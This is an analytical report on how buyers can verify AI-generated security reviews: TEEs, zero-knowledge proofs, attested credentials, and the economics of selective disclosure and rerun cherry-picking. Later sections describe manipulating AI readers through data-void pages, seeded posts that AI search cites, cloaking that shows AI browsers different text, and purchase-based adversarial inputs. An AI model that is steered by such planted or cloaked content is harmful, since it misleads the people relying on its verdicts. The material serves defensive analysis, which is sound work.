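A TEE could run the search and attest to it without a zero-knowledge proof. The choice between the two methods depends on what the buyer is willing to trust and which part of the pipeline she wants to check.

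TEEs are far cheaper than zero-knowledge proofs. Allen and colleagues report that protected hardware adds less than 7 percent to the cost of inference for an 8-billion-parameter model and close to nothing for a 70-billion-parameter model. But the buyer has to trust the chip maker, and also the data centre, because current server TEEs do not defend against someone with physical access to the machine. Zero-knowledge proofs require neither kind of trust and rely only on the difficulty of certain mathematical problems.

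Zero-knowledge proofs of the model's run itself still take a lot of computation. Allen and colleagues cite a benchmark in which proving one run of a network with about 18 million parameters took around a minute, and they consider the largest language models several orders of magnitude out of reach. But progress is fast. In *zkAgent*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) proved a coding assistant's work on a real task from start to finish in 99.74 seconds, and checking the proof took 0.28 seconds.

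A TEE has to protect every query in case someone later questions it, while V3DB produces a proof only when a client challenges a result, so undisputed queries need almost no extra computation. But the operator can refuse to produce the proof, and the buyer would have to treat that as a warning sign.

If the vendor's report already comes from a model in a TEE, running the search in the same TEE adds no new assumption. A zero-knowledge search makes more sense when another company runs the document database on ordinary machines and won't let outsiders see its contents, as with a subscription archive of patents or legal cases.

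### One report from source to credential

*πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026) puts the oracle and the model in a single TEE. The design builds on props, and Juels is a co-author. The system outputs a credential, which is a signed statement in a standard format that anyone can check without contacting the issuer. The prototype handles financial, health, email and code data.

Suppose an industry body sets up such a pipeline for security reviews. The vendor's report would come about as follows.

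1. The industry body chooses the model, writes a prompt with numbered blanks for documents, and gives each blank a whitelist of permitted sources. The enclave's measurement covers all of this.
2. The vendor checks the enclave's attestation and sends an encrypted request with the sources it wants to use, its passwords or access tokens for them, and its own public key.
3. The enclave rejects any source that is not on the whitelist. It fetches the documents over TLS and prepares them with code that is also part of the fixed configuration.
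4. It inserts the documents into the prompt and runs the model.
5. It signs a credential that contains the prompt, the model's answer and a list of the sources.
6. The buyer checks the signature, the attestation and the configuration.

Breckenridge and colleagues give a sample credential about a person's income. It includes the full prompt, an instruction to classify the person's main income from bank transactions and emails. It also includes the model's answer, "Employment, stable", with a sentence of evidence. The source list has two entries, one for a bank-data service and one for Gmail. Each entry gives the web domain and shows that the request used an access token, without revealing the token. The Gmail entry also gives the search term, "payroll".

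That search term lets a reader see that the model read only emails matching "payroll" and judge whether another term would have given a different picture. In the vendor's report, an entry reading "laboratory website, search term: passed" would be an obvious warning.

The pipeline proves well where the documents came from, because measured code opened the connection. It does not commit to a collection, because the credential has no hash of the fetched documents. If the laboratory edits its website the next day, nobody can establish what the model read. The designers could fix this by adding a hash. Gmail ran the search on its own servers, so the reader has to trust that Gmail returned every match. πCreds assumes that sources do not conspire with the user, which is reasonable for Gmail but less so for a laboratory that the vendor pays.

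The prototype also requires some trust in Google, whose cloud it runs on. Google, not the chip maker, signs the attestation that the buyer sees, and the evidence that the running program matches the published source code comes from Google's build service.

### Tying the review to the product

For software, πCreds has the vendor send its private code directly to the enclave, without an oracle. The enclave returns the review, a hash of the code and an attestation. If the product is an online service running in a TEE, its own attestation includes the hash of the code it is running. The buyer accepts the review only if the two hashes match, which guards against a vendor submitting clean code from another product. In a demonstration on a small, deliberately flawed web server, the review found a password-like key written into the code and a vulnerability to database attacks, and the code stayed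 private.

A pass gives the buyer evidence only if there is this match. It can then raise her belief to 0.80, as in the earlier example, provided that nothing else influences the model.

If the vendor ships a program for customers to install, the buyer has no running enclave to compare with. She can hash the files she receives, but the model probably reviewed source code, which has a different hash. She would need proof that the shipped program came from that source, such as a build that she or an auditor can repeat.

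Breckenridge and colleagues warn that a review may miss flaws if the code exploits weaknesses in the model, but they leave testing this to later work. They did measure how far people can shift a credential about themselves by changing the genuine data behind it, which is a separate problem from proving where the data came from.

### What the vendor still chooses

All of these proofs can be valid even if the test log never reaches the model. The table lists choices that could keep the log out and what the buyer could do about each.

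| The vendor's choice | How it keeps the log out | What the buyer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The vendor never adds the log | Require sources that the vendor can't edit |
| Snapshot date | The snapshot is older than the test | Set the date and check it in a public log |
| Whitelist | It includes the vendor's website but not the laboratory's | Use a list from an industry body |
| Account | The vendor logs in to an account that doesn't contain the log | Require the account name in the credential |
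| Query | It asks about the login module's strengths | Write the query herself |
| Number of passages | The log ranks third and the model reads two | Fix the number in the measured configuration |
| Filter | It deletes the paragraph about the flaw | Accept only approved filters |
| Index | No link leads to the log | Have measured software build the index |

The query is the easiest of these to overlook. In the example with two-number embeddings, if the vendor's question is changed to "What weaknesses does the login module have?", with an embedding of (0.9, −0.6), the test log becomes the closest passage, at a squared distance of 0.04. The encryption summary follows at 1.25 and the marketing page at 1.97. The collection, the index and the proof system are the same, but the model now receives text about the flaw.

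The user's choice of account is a subtler problem. A whitelist in πCreds restricts which websites the enclave may contact, but the user supplies the login details. A vendor with two accounts at the laboratory, one for each round of tests, could log in to the one with the better results, and the credential would still correctly give the laboratory's domain as the source. Grigor and colleagues point out a similar limit in their system, where whoever runs an agent can withhold some of its outputs, even though each released output is verifiable.

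An industry body could make most of these choices instead of the vendor by fixing the whitelist, the query, the number of passages and the filters in advance. The collection is harder to take out of the vendor's control, because a whitelist can include only sources that someone knows about. If the vendor paid a second laboratory for a test and disliked the result, a buyer who doesn't know about the test has no reason to ask for that laboratory's website to be included.

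## What can the sender gain by leaving out documents or whole runs?

A vendor can win approval by hiding unfavourable documents or failed runs, but only while the buyer is unsure how much there is to hide. For example, if the vendor doesn't show her a test log, she can assume the worst only if she knows that one exists.

### Why hiding evidence should backfire

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller of boxed apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, buyers know that the seller knows the number, and the seller may keep quiet but can't lie. Suppose the seller labels a box "at least six apples". A seller with seven could have written "at least seven" and charged more, so buyers conclude that the box contains exactly six. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore gains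 nothing by understating the number or leaving off the label.

Economists call this unravelling. In a market with many sellers, those with the fullest boxes label them. This makes the unlabelled boxes look worse, so the sellers with the next fullest boxes label theirs too, and so on. Grossman showed that a single seller faces the same pressure, because buyers think about what he would have disclosed if his box had been fuller.

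In Grossman's model, a law requiring disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying. Binding the inputs of an AI report works like the law against lying, because it stops the vendor from misstating what the model read. If unravelling always happened, the buyer would need little beyond this binding.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who has N pieces of data about a product, each of which he can report or conceal but not misreport. The buyer assumes that whatever he conceals is as bad as it could be, so he discloses everything that matters to her decision. Milgrom points out that the buyer must be able to verify both the data and the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests studying the case where the buyer can't verify N, but doesn't pursue it.

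### When the buyer doesn't know what exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold forecasts that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. One explanation is that investors can't tell whether a manager has a forecast, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news.

The vendor can do the same. Suppose the attested model has read the product's real code and passed it, so the buyer's belief is 0.80. The vendor may also have an old test log that settles whether the software is secure. Let e be the probability, in her view, that the vendor ran this test. A vendor with a clean log shows it, and a vendor with a damaging log hides it. If she sees no log, her belief becomes

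0.80(1 − e) / (0.80(1 − e) + 0.20).

If she is certain that the vendor ran the test, e is 1 and her belief falls to zero, as Grossman and Milgrom would predict. If she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it did, her belief falls only to 0.67 and she still approves. The vendor can safely hide a damaging log as long as she thinks there is at least a 25 percent chance that nobody ran the test.

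An attestation doesn't help her here, because it covers only what the model read. Even a commitment to a whole document collection shows only what the vendor put into it. To bring about unravelling, she needs evidence from another source that the log exists, such as the testing laboratory's list of clients.

### Picking three findings out of ten

Hiding evidence can also make the remaining evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose independent testers have produced ten genuine findings about the vendor's software. Each finding is favourable with probability 0.8 if the software is secure and 0.4 if it is insecure. Given whether the software is secure, the findings are independent of one another.

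The vendor gives the attested model three findings, all favourable. Each one is twice as likely if the software is secure, so three of them multiply the odds by eight. Read at face value, they raise the belief from 0.30 to

0.3 × 0.8³ / (0.3 × 0.8³ + 0.7 × 0.4³) ≈ 0.77.

But suppose the vendor always shows the best three of the ten. It can show three favourable findings whenever at least three of the ten are favourable. This is almost certain for secure software (probability 0.9999) and still very likely for insecure software (0.83). The correct belief is therefore

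0.3 × 0.9999 / (0.3 × 0.9999 + 0.7 × 0.83) ≈ 0.34.

The three documents are the same in both cases, and a model that reads only those three can't tell that the other seven exist. The buyer has to make the correction herself, so she needs to know how many findings the vendor chose from.

| Findings the vendor chose from | Belief after three favourable ones |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 0.48 |
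| 10 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 0.30 |

These figures assume that the vendor had to show exactly three. Milgrom considers a similar limit, where the buyer can take in only k of the N pieces of data, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the k most favourable. Retrieval software that gives the model only a few passages also sets a limit like this.

If the vendor could have shown more and the buyer knows that ten findings exist, she should assume that the seven missing findings are all unfavourable, which puts her belief at about 0.002. The vendor then does best to show every favourable finding it has, and it wins approval if it has at least seven.

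A limit on the number of documents would do less harm if the vendor didn't choose which ones to include. Suppose measured software picked three of the ten findings at random. The buyer would approve if all three were favourable, which happens with probability 0.512 for secure software and 0.064 for insecure software. She would be right 81 percent of the time. When the vendor picks the best three, she always rejects and is right 70 percent of the time.

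However, selected results can sometimes be more informative than random ones. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, compare an evaluator who sees n random observations with one who sees the best n of a larger number k, and who knows k. If the observations are scores with normally distributed errors, the evaluator who sees the selected scores makes better decisions. The highest of ten such scores is inflated, but it varies only about 59 percent as much as a single random score, so the evaluator can subtract the expected inflation and get a more precise measurement. Selection makes the evaluator's decisions worse if the errors follow an exponential distribution, and makes no difference if they follow a Gumbel distribution.

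Di Tillio and colleagues also describe an evaluator who could forbid selection but may prefer to allow it, because a researcher who can pick the best results has more reason to collect many.

Little of this helps the vendor's buyer. Yes-or-no findings violate the condition under which selection is harmless or beneficial, because a "favourable" finding picked from ten looks the same as any other. The buyer also rarely knows k, the number of tests the vendor ran, and uncertainty about k tends to harm the evaluator. She would do better to ask for numerical scores from a known number of tests than for a few favourable findings.

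### Showing the best of several runs

The vendor can hide whole runs as well as documents. If the first report ends in "fail", the vendor can run the model again with a different random seed, a new order of documents or a reworded prompt. Baumann and colleagues found that such changes can be enough to change a conclusion. The vendor then forwards the first report that ends in "pass", which has a valid attestation.

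Take the pass rates from earlier, 0.95 for secure software and 0.10 for insecure software, and suppose the tries are independent. The probability that insecure software passes at least once in n tries is

1 − 0.90ⁿ.

*A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) derives the same formula for a researcher who tests a new algorithm N times and publishes only the best result. If the algorithm is no better than the old one and each test has a probability α of looking significant by chance, the probability that the researcher can report a false success is 1 − (1 − α)^N.

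| Tries | Insecure software passes at least once | Buyer's belief after one displayed pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.40 |

A single passing result no longer persuades the buyer if the sender may have run the model six times and shown her only the best result. Six runs of a language model cost very little, so she should rarely rule out that possibility.

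Real tries are correlated, because one model tends to make the same mistakes on similar inputs. Suppose half of the 10 percent error rate comes from flaws that the model fails to detect on every try. Then 5 percent of insecure products always pass, and the rest pass about 5.3 percent of tries. An insecure product then has a 0.31 probability of passing at least once in six tries, and a pass stops being persuasive once the vendor could have made ten tries. If all of the model's errors were of this kind, rerunning would gain the vendor nothing.

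The vendor can work against this by changing its inputs between tries. A failing report usually gives reasons, and the vendor can also address them in the next draft of its documentation, so its chance of a pass may rise with every attempt. The number of tries that makes a pass worthless could therefore be above or below six, and someone would have to measure it for the particular model and task.

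The buyer can also ask for more than one pass. If she demands three and the tries are independent, a vendor with insecure software needs many more tries to get them, and three passes remain persuasive as long as the vendor couldn't have made 24 or more tries. But requiring more passes doesn't help with flaws that the model always misses.

### How a sender can persuade despite hidden runs

Hidden runs are a problem for the vendor too, because a buyer who suspects six tries won't approve even a vendor that made only one. Arieli and Stewart show how a sender can overcome this suspicion by using a stricter test.

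In their example, a seller wants a buyer to adopt a product that is equally likely to be high or low quality. The buyer adopts it if she is at least 75 percent sure the quality is high. If the seller could commit to one public test, its best choice would be a test that passes every high-quality product and a third of the low-quality ones. The buyer would then adopt with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3.

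Now suppose the seller tests in private and the buyer doesn't know how many tests it can run. After each test, there is a probability r that no more are possible, so the average number is 1/r. The seller runs the same test as often as it can. It shows one pass if it has any and otherwise shows a fail. Arieli and Stewart let this test pass every high-quality product and pass a low-quality one with probability r/(r + 2). The probability that a low-quality product fails every time is then

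Σ r(1 − r)^(k−1) × (2/(r + 2))^k = 2/3,

where k is the number of tests. So a third of low-quality products end up with a pass to show, as they would under full commitment, and the buyer again adopts with probability 2/3.

| r | Average number of tests | Pass rate of a low-quality product in each test | Belief if she took a pass at face value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
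| 0.1 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The buyer knows that the seller may have hidden some fails, so she discounts the pass, and her belief is exactly 0.75 in every row. Each test has to be stricter if she suspects that the seller ran more of them.

The result still holds under some doubt about whether the sender can run any test, and Arieli and Stewart show exactly how much. Silence has to lead to the outcome the sender likes least, so the chance of having no test must not exceed the probability of that outcome in any state of the world. The vendor's ideal test never fails secure software, so in this case the result holds only if the vendor can certainly run a test. The loss from a little doubt is small, though. If there is a 5 percent chance that the vendor couldn't get a review at all, it can still win approval with probability at least 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57.

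### When hidden runs cost the sender

Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, find cases in which the sender does lose. Their motivating example is the drug industry, where companies register some trials in advance but can run others later and withhold the results. In the model, the sender first runs a public test, then may run more in private and show only the results it likes. The receiver doesn't know how many extra tests the sender can run.

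They give an example in which the receiver can choose 0, 2 or 3, and the sender's payoff equals the number the receiver chooses. She chooses 0 if she thinks the probability of a good state is below one-third, 3 if she thinks it is above two-thirds, and 2 in between. If her initial belief is below one-third, the sender's best public test sometimes raises it to exactly one-third, which is just enough for her to choose 2.

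But a sender who can run another test is now tempted to run one that reveals the true state, and to show the result only if the state is good. The receiver then chooses 3 instead of 2. If the state is bad, the sender says nothing and hopes the receiver still chooses 2.

This temptation makes the receiver distrust silence. Suppose half of all senders can run an extra test. When the public test has raised the receiver's belief in the good state to one-third, silence comes from every sender in the bad state (probability 2/3) but only half in the good state (1/6). Her belief after silence is therefore (1/6) / (1/6 + 2/3) = 0.2, so she chooses 0, which also hurts senders who had no extra test to run.

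Dai and colleagues call a belief credible if the sender couldn't gain by proving any state that the belief still allows. In settings where higher states call for higher actions, they prove that a sender can always get the full persuasion payoff in some equilibrium if its best test leads only to credible beliefs. If the test leads to a belief that isn't credible, the sender gets less than that under certain kinds of receiver uncertainty about the number of extra tests, such as when many different numbers are about equally likely.

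The buyer can only approve or reject the software. A pass already leads to approval, which the vendor prefers, and after a fail the buyer knows that the software is insecure. Both beliefs are credible, so the vendor can still win approval with probability 0.6. The vendor would have a problem if the buyer had a third option, such as a small pilot, and the vendor hoped to turn a pilot into a full contract.

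Even with two options, 0.6 is only the vendor's best case. If the number of extra tests is unlimited, there is also an equilibrium in which the receiver treats anything short of proof as a sign of hidden bad news. The vendor then has to reveal the truth from the start, and wins approval only when its software is secure, which has probability 0.3.

The sender's difficulty disappears if the receiver knows exactly how many extra tests the sender can run. If the number is five, the sender can run five meaningless tests and disclose all the results, which proves that it has hidden nothing. It then gets the full persuasion payoff in every equilibrium. If the receiver is nearly certain of the number, the sender can get almost the full payoff, but only in some equilibria. So a vendor that expects suspicion has good reason to want an outsider to count its runs.

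### Why an attested model gives the sender less freedom

The two papers give the sender different powers, and a vendor with an attested model has fewer powers than either.

| | Arieli and Stewart | Dai and colleagues | Vendor with an attested model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | Private | Public | Private |
| Design of each test | Free choice | Free choice | Fixed model, free choice of inputs |
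| What the receiver learns about a displayed test | Its design and result | Its design and result | The model, the verdict and any bound inputs |
| Unexpected evidence that proves a state | She may disregard it | She has to believe it | A single verdict never proves a state |

The last row explains why the papers seemed to disagree. In Arieli and Stewart's main model, the receiver can respond to an unusual test by choosing the action the sender likes least, even if the result is conclusive. This threat keeps the sender from running the extra revealing test that causes the problem in Dai and colleagues' example. Arieli and Stewart also study the stricter rule and find that their result still holds if the beliefs are credible. The two papers therefore agree about a buyer who can only approve or reject.

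Neither result carries over directly to the attested model, because the vendor can't adjust how strict the model is. A vendor expected to try six times would want a test that passes all secure software and only 8.9 percent of insecure software. Insecure software would then have a 3/7 chance of passing at least once in six tries, which the buyer will accept. The model actually passes 10 percent of insecure software, and that small difference reduces the vendor's chance of approval from 0.6 to zero if the buyer accepts single passes only.

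A fixed model also limits the temptation that Dai and colleagues describe, since the vendor can't order a review that settles the question for certain. But if the inputs are unbound, the vendor can again choose any verdict it likes. Both papers assume that the sender doesn't know the truth when it designs its tests, but a vendor often has a good idea of how secure its own software is.

### Counting and recording runs

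An attested pipeline could give the buyer evidence about the number of runs in several ways. The simplest is for the buyer to send a fresh nonce for each review, which rules out reports that the vendor collected before she asked. But the vendor can still use the same nonce in a second run. If the measured software also derives the sampling seed from the nonce, and nobody can alter the other settings, the same input always gives the same report, so the vendor gains nothing by rerunning it.

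A run counter numbers the reports, so a buyer who receives report number 4 knows that three others exist. She can ask for them and treat a refusal as bad news, so unravelling works again. But the count is hard to protect. If the enclave stores it only in memory, the vendor can reset it by restarting the machine or begin a new count on a second machine. Some service outside the vendor's control has to keep a single count for each product and recognise the product each time it runs. If the service identifies the product by the hash of its code, the vendor can restart the count at 1 by changing one comment.

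With an append-only log, the buyer can look up the earlier runs without asking the vendor. The enclave should log each run before the model starts writing. If it waited until the model finished, the vendor could read the report as the model writes it and cut the power when the verdict looks bad, leaving no entry for that run.

The strongest safeguard is registration, under which the vendor declares its files, its prompt and the number of runs before the first one, as researchers do for clinical trials. Medicine shows that a duty to report needs enforcement. In a 2020 study cited by Dai and colleagues, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre found that only 40.9 percent of 4,209 trials required to submit results to American regulators did so by the one-year deadline. An enclave could enforce at least part of the declaration by rejecting any run whose inputs don't match the registered hashes.

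### Rehearsing on a copy

The vendor can get around all four measures by first testing drafts of its documents on a copy of the model elsewhere until one passes. It then registers that draft, asks the buyer for a nonce and runs the official pipeline once. The run matches the registration, the nonce is fresh, the counter reads 1, and the log contains only the passing run.

Practice runs are easy to hide when the model has open weights. The vendor can run the model on its own machines with the same settings as the official pipeline, as often as it likes, and nobody else will have a record. With a closed model, the vendor has to send its drafts to the company that runs the model. That company could count the runs and tell the buyer, although the vendor might use a different account or practise on a similar model. Cheng and You found that persuasion skills learned against one model carried over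 to others.

How much rehearsal helps depends on why a draft passed. If it passed because of chance in the sampling, the official run will still pass insecure software only 10 percent of the time. A draft that passed because of its wording will pass again. If the verdict depends entirely on the draft, and the vendor prepares six drafts whose verdicts are independent, the official run passes insecure software with probability 0.47, the same as if the vendor had hidden five runs.

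Rehearsal is reliable if the model gives the same verdict whenever it reads the same draft, but trying new drafts is useless if the model makes the same mistake on all of them. A vendor is therefore best off with a model that is consistent on any one text but easily swayed by small changes to it.

The buyer's best defence is to withhold something the vendor would need to rehearse realistically. She can hold back her question until the vendor has committed to its files. She can also have the enclave use her nonce to choose a prompt at random from a large public set. To be sure of a pass, the vendor then needs documents that pass under every prompt in the set.

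Open weights also help the buyer, because she can run the same model on reworded versions of the inputs if the vendor shows them to her. A draft that passed only because of its exact wording would fail most of these runs, since insecure software passes about one time in ten. If the inputs are private, measured software can reword them inside the enclave and report the share of runs that pass. Either method can reveal that a pass depended on lucky wording, but not that a document is missing, because every reworded version leaves out the same test log.

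### What a log of verdict frequencies can do

A log could also publish only totals, such as 600 passes in the last 1,000 reviews. The buyer can compare these with what she knows about software in general. If 30 percent of products are secure, a pass can raise her belief that a product is secure to at most 0.3 divided by the share of products that pass. Once that share exceeds 60 percent, her belief should be below one half, and she should stop trusting passes.

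This check also detects rehearsal. With honest inputs, 35.5 percent of products would pass. If every vendor rehearsed six drafts as described above, about 63 percent would pass, and that higher rate would be visible in the log even though each vendor made only one official run.

A log of totals doesn't show which products passed. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) studies a sender who can secretly change its test as long as the overall frequency of each message stays the same. Its main example is a used-car seller with the same numbers as the vendor. Of every 100 cars, 30 are good and 70 are bad, so the seller's best test passes all the good ones and 30 of the bad ones.

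The seller earns 2 from each car it sells, whatever the quality. An unsold good car is worth 1 to it, and an unsold bad one is worth nothing. The promised test passes 60 cars and fails 40, which earns the seller 120. If it instead fails all 30 good cars and passes 60 bad ones, the totals stay the same, but it earns 150 because it keeps the good cars. Buyers foresee this and ignore the verdicts. Lin and Liu prove that the seller can't convey any useful information to buyers in this case.

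They contrast the car seller with a school that grades students for employers. The chances and the employer's threshold are the same as in the car example, but the school earns 2 from placing a strong student and 1 from placing a weak one. Passing a weak student in place of a strong one would leave the school worse off, so employers can trust its grades as long as the share of passes stays at 60 percent.

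A vendor that wants approval equally whether or not its software is secure falls between the two, because it neither gains nor loses from a swap. Lin and Liu count every test as credible in this case, so publishing the frequencies is enough for the full persuasion payoff of 0.6. That would no longer hold if the vendor wanted approval even slightly more when its software was insecure. Vendors of insecure software may need a pass more than those with other ways to prove their quality, which would make them like the car seller. A vendor that expects to pay for security breaches is more like the school.

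A log of totals also needs many comparable products. A buyer considering a vendor's only product learns little from a frequency of one out of one. A vendor with many products can add worthless ones that are bound to fail, which lowers its pass rate without losing it any sales. To prevent this, the log would have to count only products that customers use.

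## What if the sources are genuine but the sender has shaped what they say?

An oracle or a signature proves who said something, but not that it is true, so a vendor that influences a genuine source can get a misleading report without forging or omitting documents or hiding a run. The buyer's main protection is then how hard it is to change the source's content, which depends on how much of the source the vendor controls.

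| Source | What the vendor can change | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Its own records, such as a bug tracker | Any entry, including old ones | Almost nothing |
| Its own website | Any page, and which visitors see which version | Almost nothing |
| Public websites that accept posts | It can add posts but not edit other people's | Little money and some time |
| Another organisation's records, such as a laboratory's test results | It can add entries by doing something that the organisation records | The price of the test or purchase |
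| A sensor, such as a camera | The scene in front of it | The price of staging the scene |

### A price for every change

Juels and Koushanfar expected authenticated sources to limit attacks on models, because attackers can no longer submit whatever they like. Bob, the loan applicant in their example, can't use invented bank statements, but he could borrow money from a friend for a month so that his genuine statements show a higher balance.

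Breckenridge and colleagues give a precise definition of this kind of attack, which they call a source-constrained adversarial example. An adversarial example is an input that someone has designed to make a model answer wrongly. Their definition has four parts:

1. A set C of permitted inputs, meaning data that the real sources could return. Someone who wants a credential for expertise in home espresso can add purchases to her shopping history, but she can't rewrite old ones or add products that the shop doesn't sell.
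2. A cost c(x, x̂) for changing the original data x into x̂.
3. A budget ε, the most she can spend.
4. A set A(x̂) of acceptable answers for the data x̂. It is a set because a judgment such as "7 out of 10" rarely has a single right answer.

If M(x̂) is the model's answer, the attack succeeds when she finds some x̂ in C with

c(x, x̂) ≤ ε and M(x̂) ∉ A(x̂).

In other words, she can afford the change, and the model's answer is not an acceptable one for the changed data.

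Research on adversarial examples usually measures how small a change is, such as how far the pixels of an image shift, because the attacker doesn't want anyone to notice. That measure doesn't suit attested reports. The receiver never sees the data inside the TEE, so the attacker doesn't need to make the change subtle. It is also unclear whether one extra purchase would count as a noticeable change. The attacker is limited by the financial or social cost of making the change. A cost function can also reflect that opening a bank account is cheaper than buying a house, and that two changes together may cost more or less than they would separately.

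The definition judges the answer against the changed data, not the original. If the vendor repairs its login module, the new code deserves a pass, so the repair is not an attack. But someone who buys exactly what an espresso expert would buy and never opens the boxes has the same shopping history as a real expert, so the definition accepts a high score for both. It covers data that the model misreads but not data that would mislead any careful reader, and the software buyer has to worry about both.

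### Records and pages that the vendor writes

The vendor can easily edit its own bug tracker, so an oracle adds almost nothing here. Regular hash commitments help a little. If the vendor had published a hash of the tracker every month, it couldn't delete an old entry without creating a mismatch with the published hashes, but it could still have left the flaw out from the start.

A vendor's web pages matter more if the pipeline lets the model search the web, because the model may then find them by itself. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The team published one page on each of 56 data voids, which are topics on which the web held little reliable information, and then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The planted page appeared in 31 percent of the answers, nearly always as a cited source.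 The figure was 42 percent for pages on an established site or on a new site that the team had manually submitted for indexing.

Readers saw a caution with only 26.8 percent of the planted content that the models cited or used, and asking in a sceptical tone reduced the attack's success only slightly. Guerra and colleagues also identified five features that make a page more likely to be retrieved and cited: correct technical terms, an early summary, citations, statistics and safety advice. Good pages also have these features, so a filter can't use them to detect planted pages.

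A small vendor's new product may well be a data void, since few people besides the vendor have written about it. The study's questions contained the terms from the planted pages, just as a question about the vendor's product would contain its name.

The vendor doesn't need its own website. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) collected 17,211 citations from ten AI search services and found that between 20.5 and 70.8 percent of each service's citations went to its top 20 sites. They also tested 22 publishing platforms linked to frequently cited sites. On 15 of them, a newcomer could open an account and post with little or moderate difficulty.

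The team then published posts about a concept it had invented, and eight of the ten services cited them within a week. The platform mattered more than the number of posts. In tests on matched topics, one article on a platform that a service often cited had more effect than 20 posts on platforms it rarely cited, and a self-hosted blog was still uncited after 40 posts. The team also paid a marketing firm $14 to promote a made-up research topic. The firm published 13 posts on five platforms, and one AI service cited its material within an hour.

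These results show what is possible when nobody else has written about a subject. Southern (2026) points out in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that the posts on other topics mostly had no effect. Liu and colleagues don't claim that a publisher can reliably steer arbitrary answers, and their $14 purchase was a single case. Both teams measured whether planted material appeared in answers, not whether it changed a verdict.

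Planted pages do less for a company when they compete with other sources. Some companies publish lists of the best products in their field and put themselves first. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* that Google's AI summaries now cite such lists 38 percent less, and that 83 percent of the AI answers that use one don't mention the company that wrote it. Southern (2026) reports in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* that Google's spam rules also cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, though they are hard to enforce at the source.

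An attested pipeline can be stricter than a search engine because its whitelist can exclude every site that accepts posts from the public. But the model would then miss genuine warnings that customers and security researchers post on those sites.

### Pages that only the model sees

A website can send one text to AI systems and another to people. Search engines have long fought this practice, known as cloaking. The security company SPLX tested it on Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, using web pages for five invented job candidates. The server sent AI systems a version of one candidate's page with grander job titles and extra claims about leadership. SPLX's *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) reports that Atlas gave that candidate 88 points out of 100 and ranked her first. When the testers gave the model the page that people see, she scored 26 and came last.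 The other four scores stayed the same.

SPLX sells protection against such attacks and reports only one ranking for each version of the page. The false claims themselves raised the score, and they would probably have done so on an ordinary page too. Cloaking hid the claims, so a recruiter who opened the page would have seen nothing wrong.

Many websites can already tell software from people. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) found that 46 percent of sites check for properties that exist only in automated browsers. *A Whole New World* (2025) argues that AI agents are especially easy to recognise because they have distinctive and predictable fingerprints.

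A site may have harmless or defensive reasons for treating AI systems differently. The developer Vincent Schmalbach fetched a TIME article and found that the magazine gives AI crawlers a plain-text copy with advertisements that people never see (*TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In*, 2026). Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) introduces a tool that sends AI-written decoy pages to crawlers that ignore a site's request to stay away. The marketer King, in *Quick Tip* (2026), recommends cloaking for language models in some cases, partly to stop competitors from using ChatGPT to copy a company's content. So if the buyer finds two versions of a page, this alone doesn't prove that the vendor meant to deceive her.

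An oracle can't rule out cloaking, because the vendor's server did send the text that the model read. If the credential includes that text, the buyer can open the page herself and compare. A hash is less useful, because pages often change slightly between visits, and any change gives a different hash. The pipeline could also fetch each page a second time with a request that looks like an ordinary browser's, but a site that checks for automated browsers might recognise it. If the page is behind a login that only the vendor has, the buyer can't make the comparison.

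### How far can $20 of purchases move a score?

The vendor has less control over other organisations' records, because it can change them only by doing something those organisations record. Breckenridge and colleagues measured how much protection this gives in one case, a credential that rates a shopper's expertise in electronics and technology out of 10. A review site could use it to decide whose product reviews deserve more weight.

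The team used real Amazon shopping histories, with 20 purchases each and an average total of $550. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, scored each shopper's expertise from their history. Nobody knew how expert the shoppers were, so the team also had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 score them, and measured error as the distance between Qwen's score and the nearest of those three. The simulated attacker could add purchases up to a budget but couldn't change or remove old ones. The pipeline ignored purchases under $10 so that an attacker couldn't flood the history with tiny ones.

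| What the attacker could do | Mean error over 100 samples, in points out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 |
| Add up to $20 of purchases | 1.24 |
| Add up to $100 of purchases | 1.75 |
| Put any text into the input | Arbitrarily large, at no cost |

Authenticating the source therefore made the attack cost money, but not much. The first $20, about 4 percent of the average shopper's spending, added 0.79 points of error, and the next $80 added only 0.51. One extra purchase generally worked best, which may mean the effect levels off or the team's search missed better combinations. The real cost could be lower, because an attacker can keep the goods or may be able to return them.

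The search was simple, so a determined attacker could probably do better, and the team treats its figures as a lower bound. But a larger model would probably be harder to mislead than Qwen.

The reference scores are also uncertain. The three large models' scores differed by 1 to 2 points, about as much as the errors the attack produced. The scores for expertise were also based only on a shopping history, which can't distinguish an expert from someone who shops like one.

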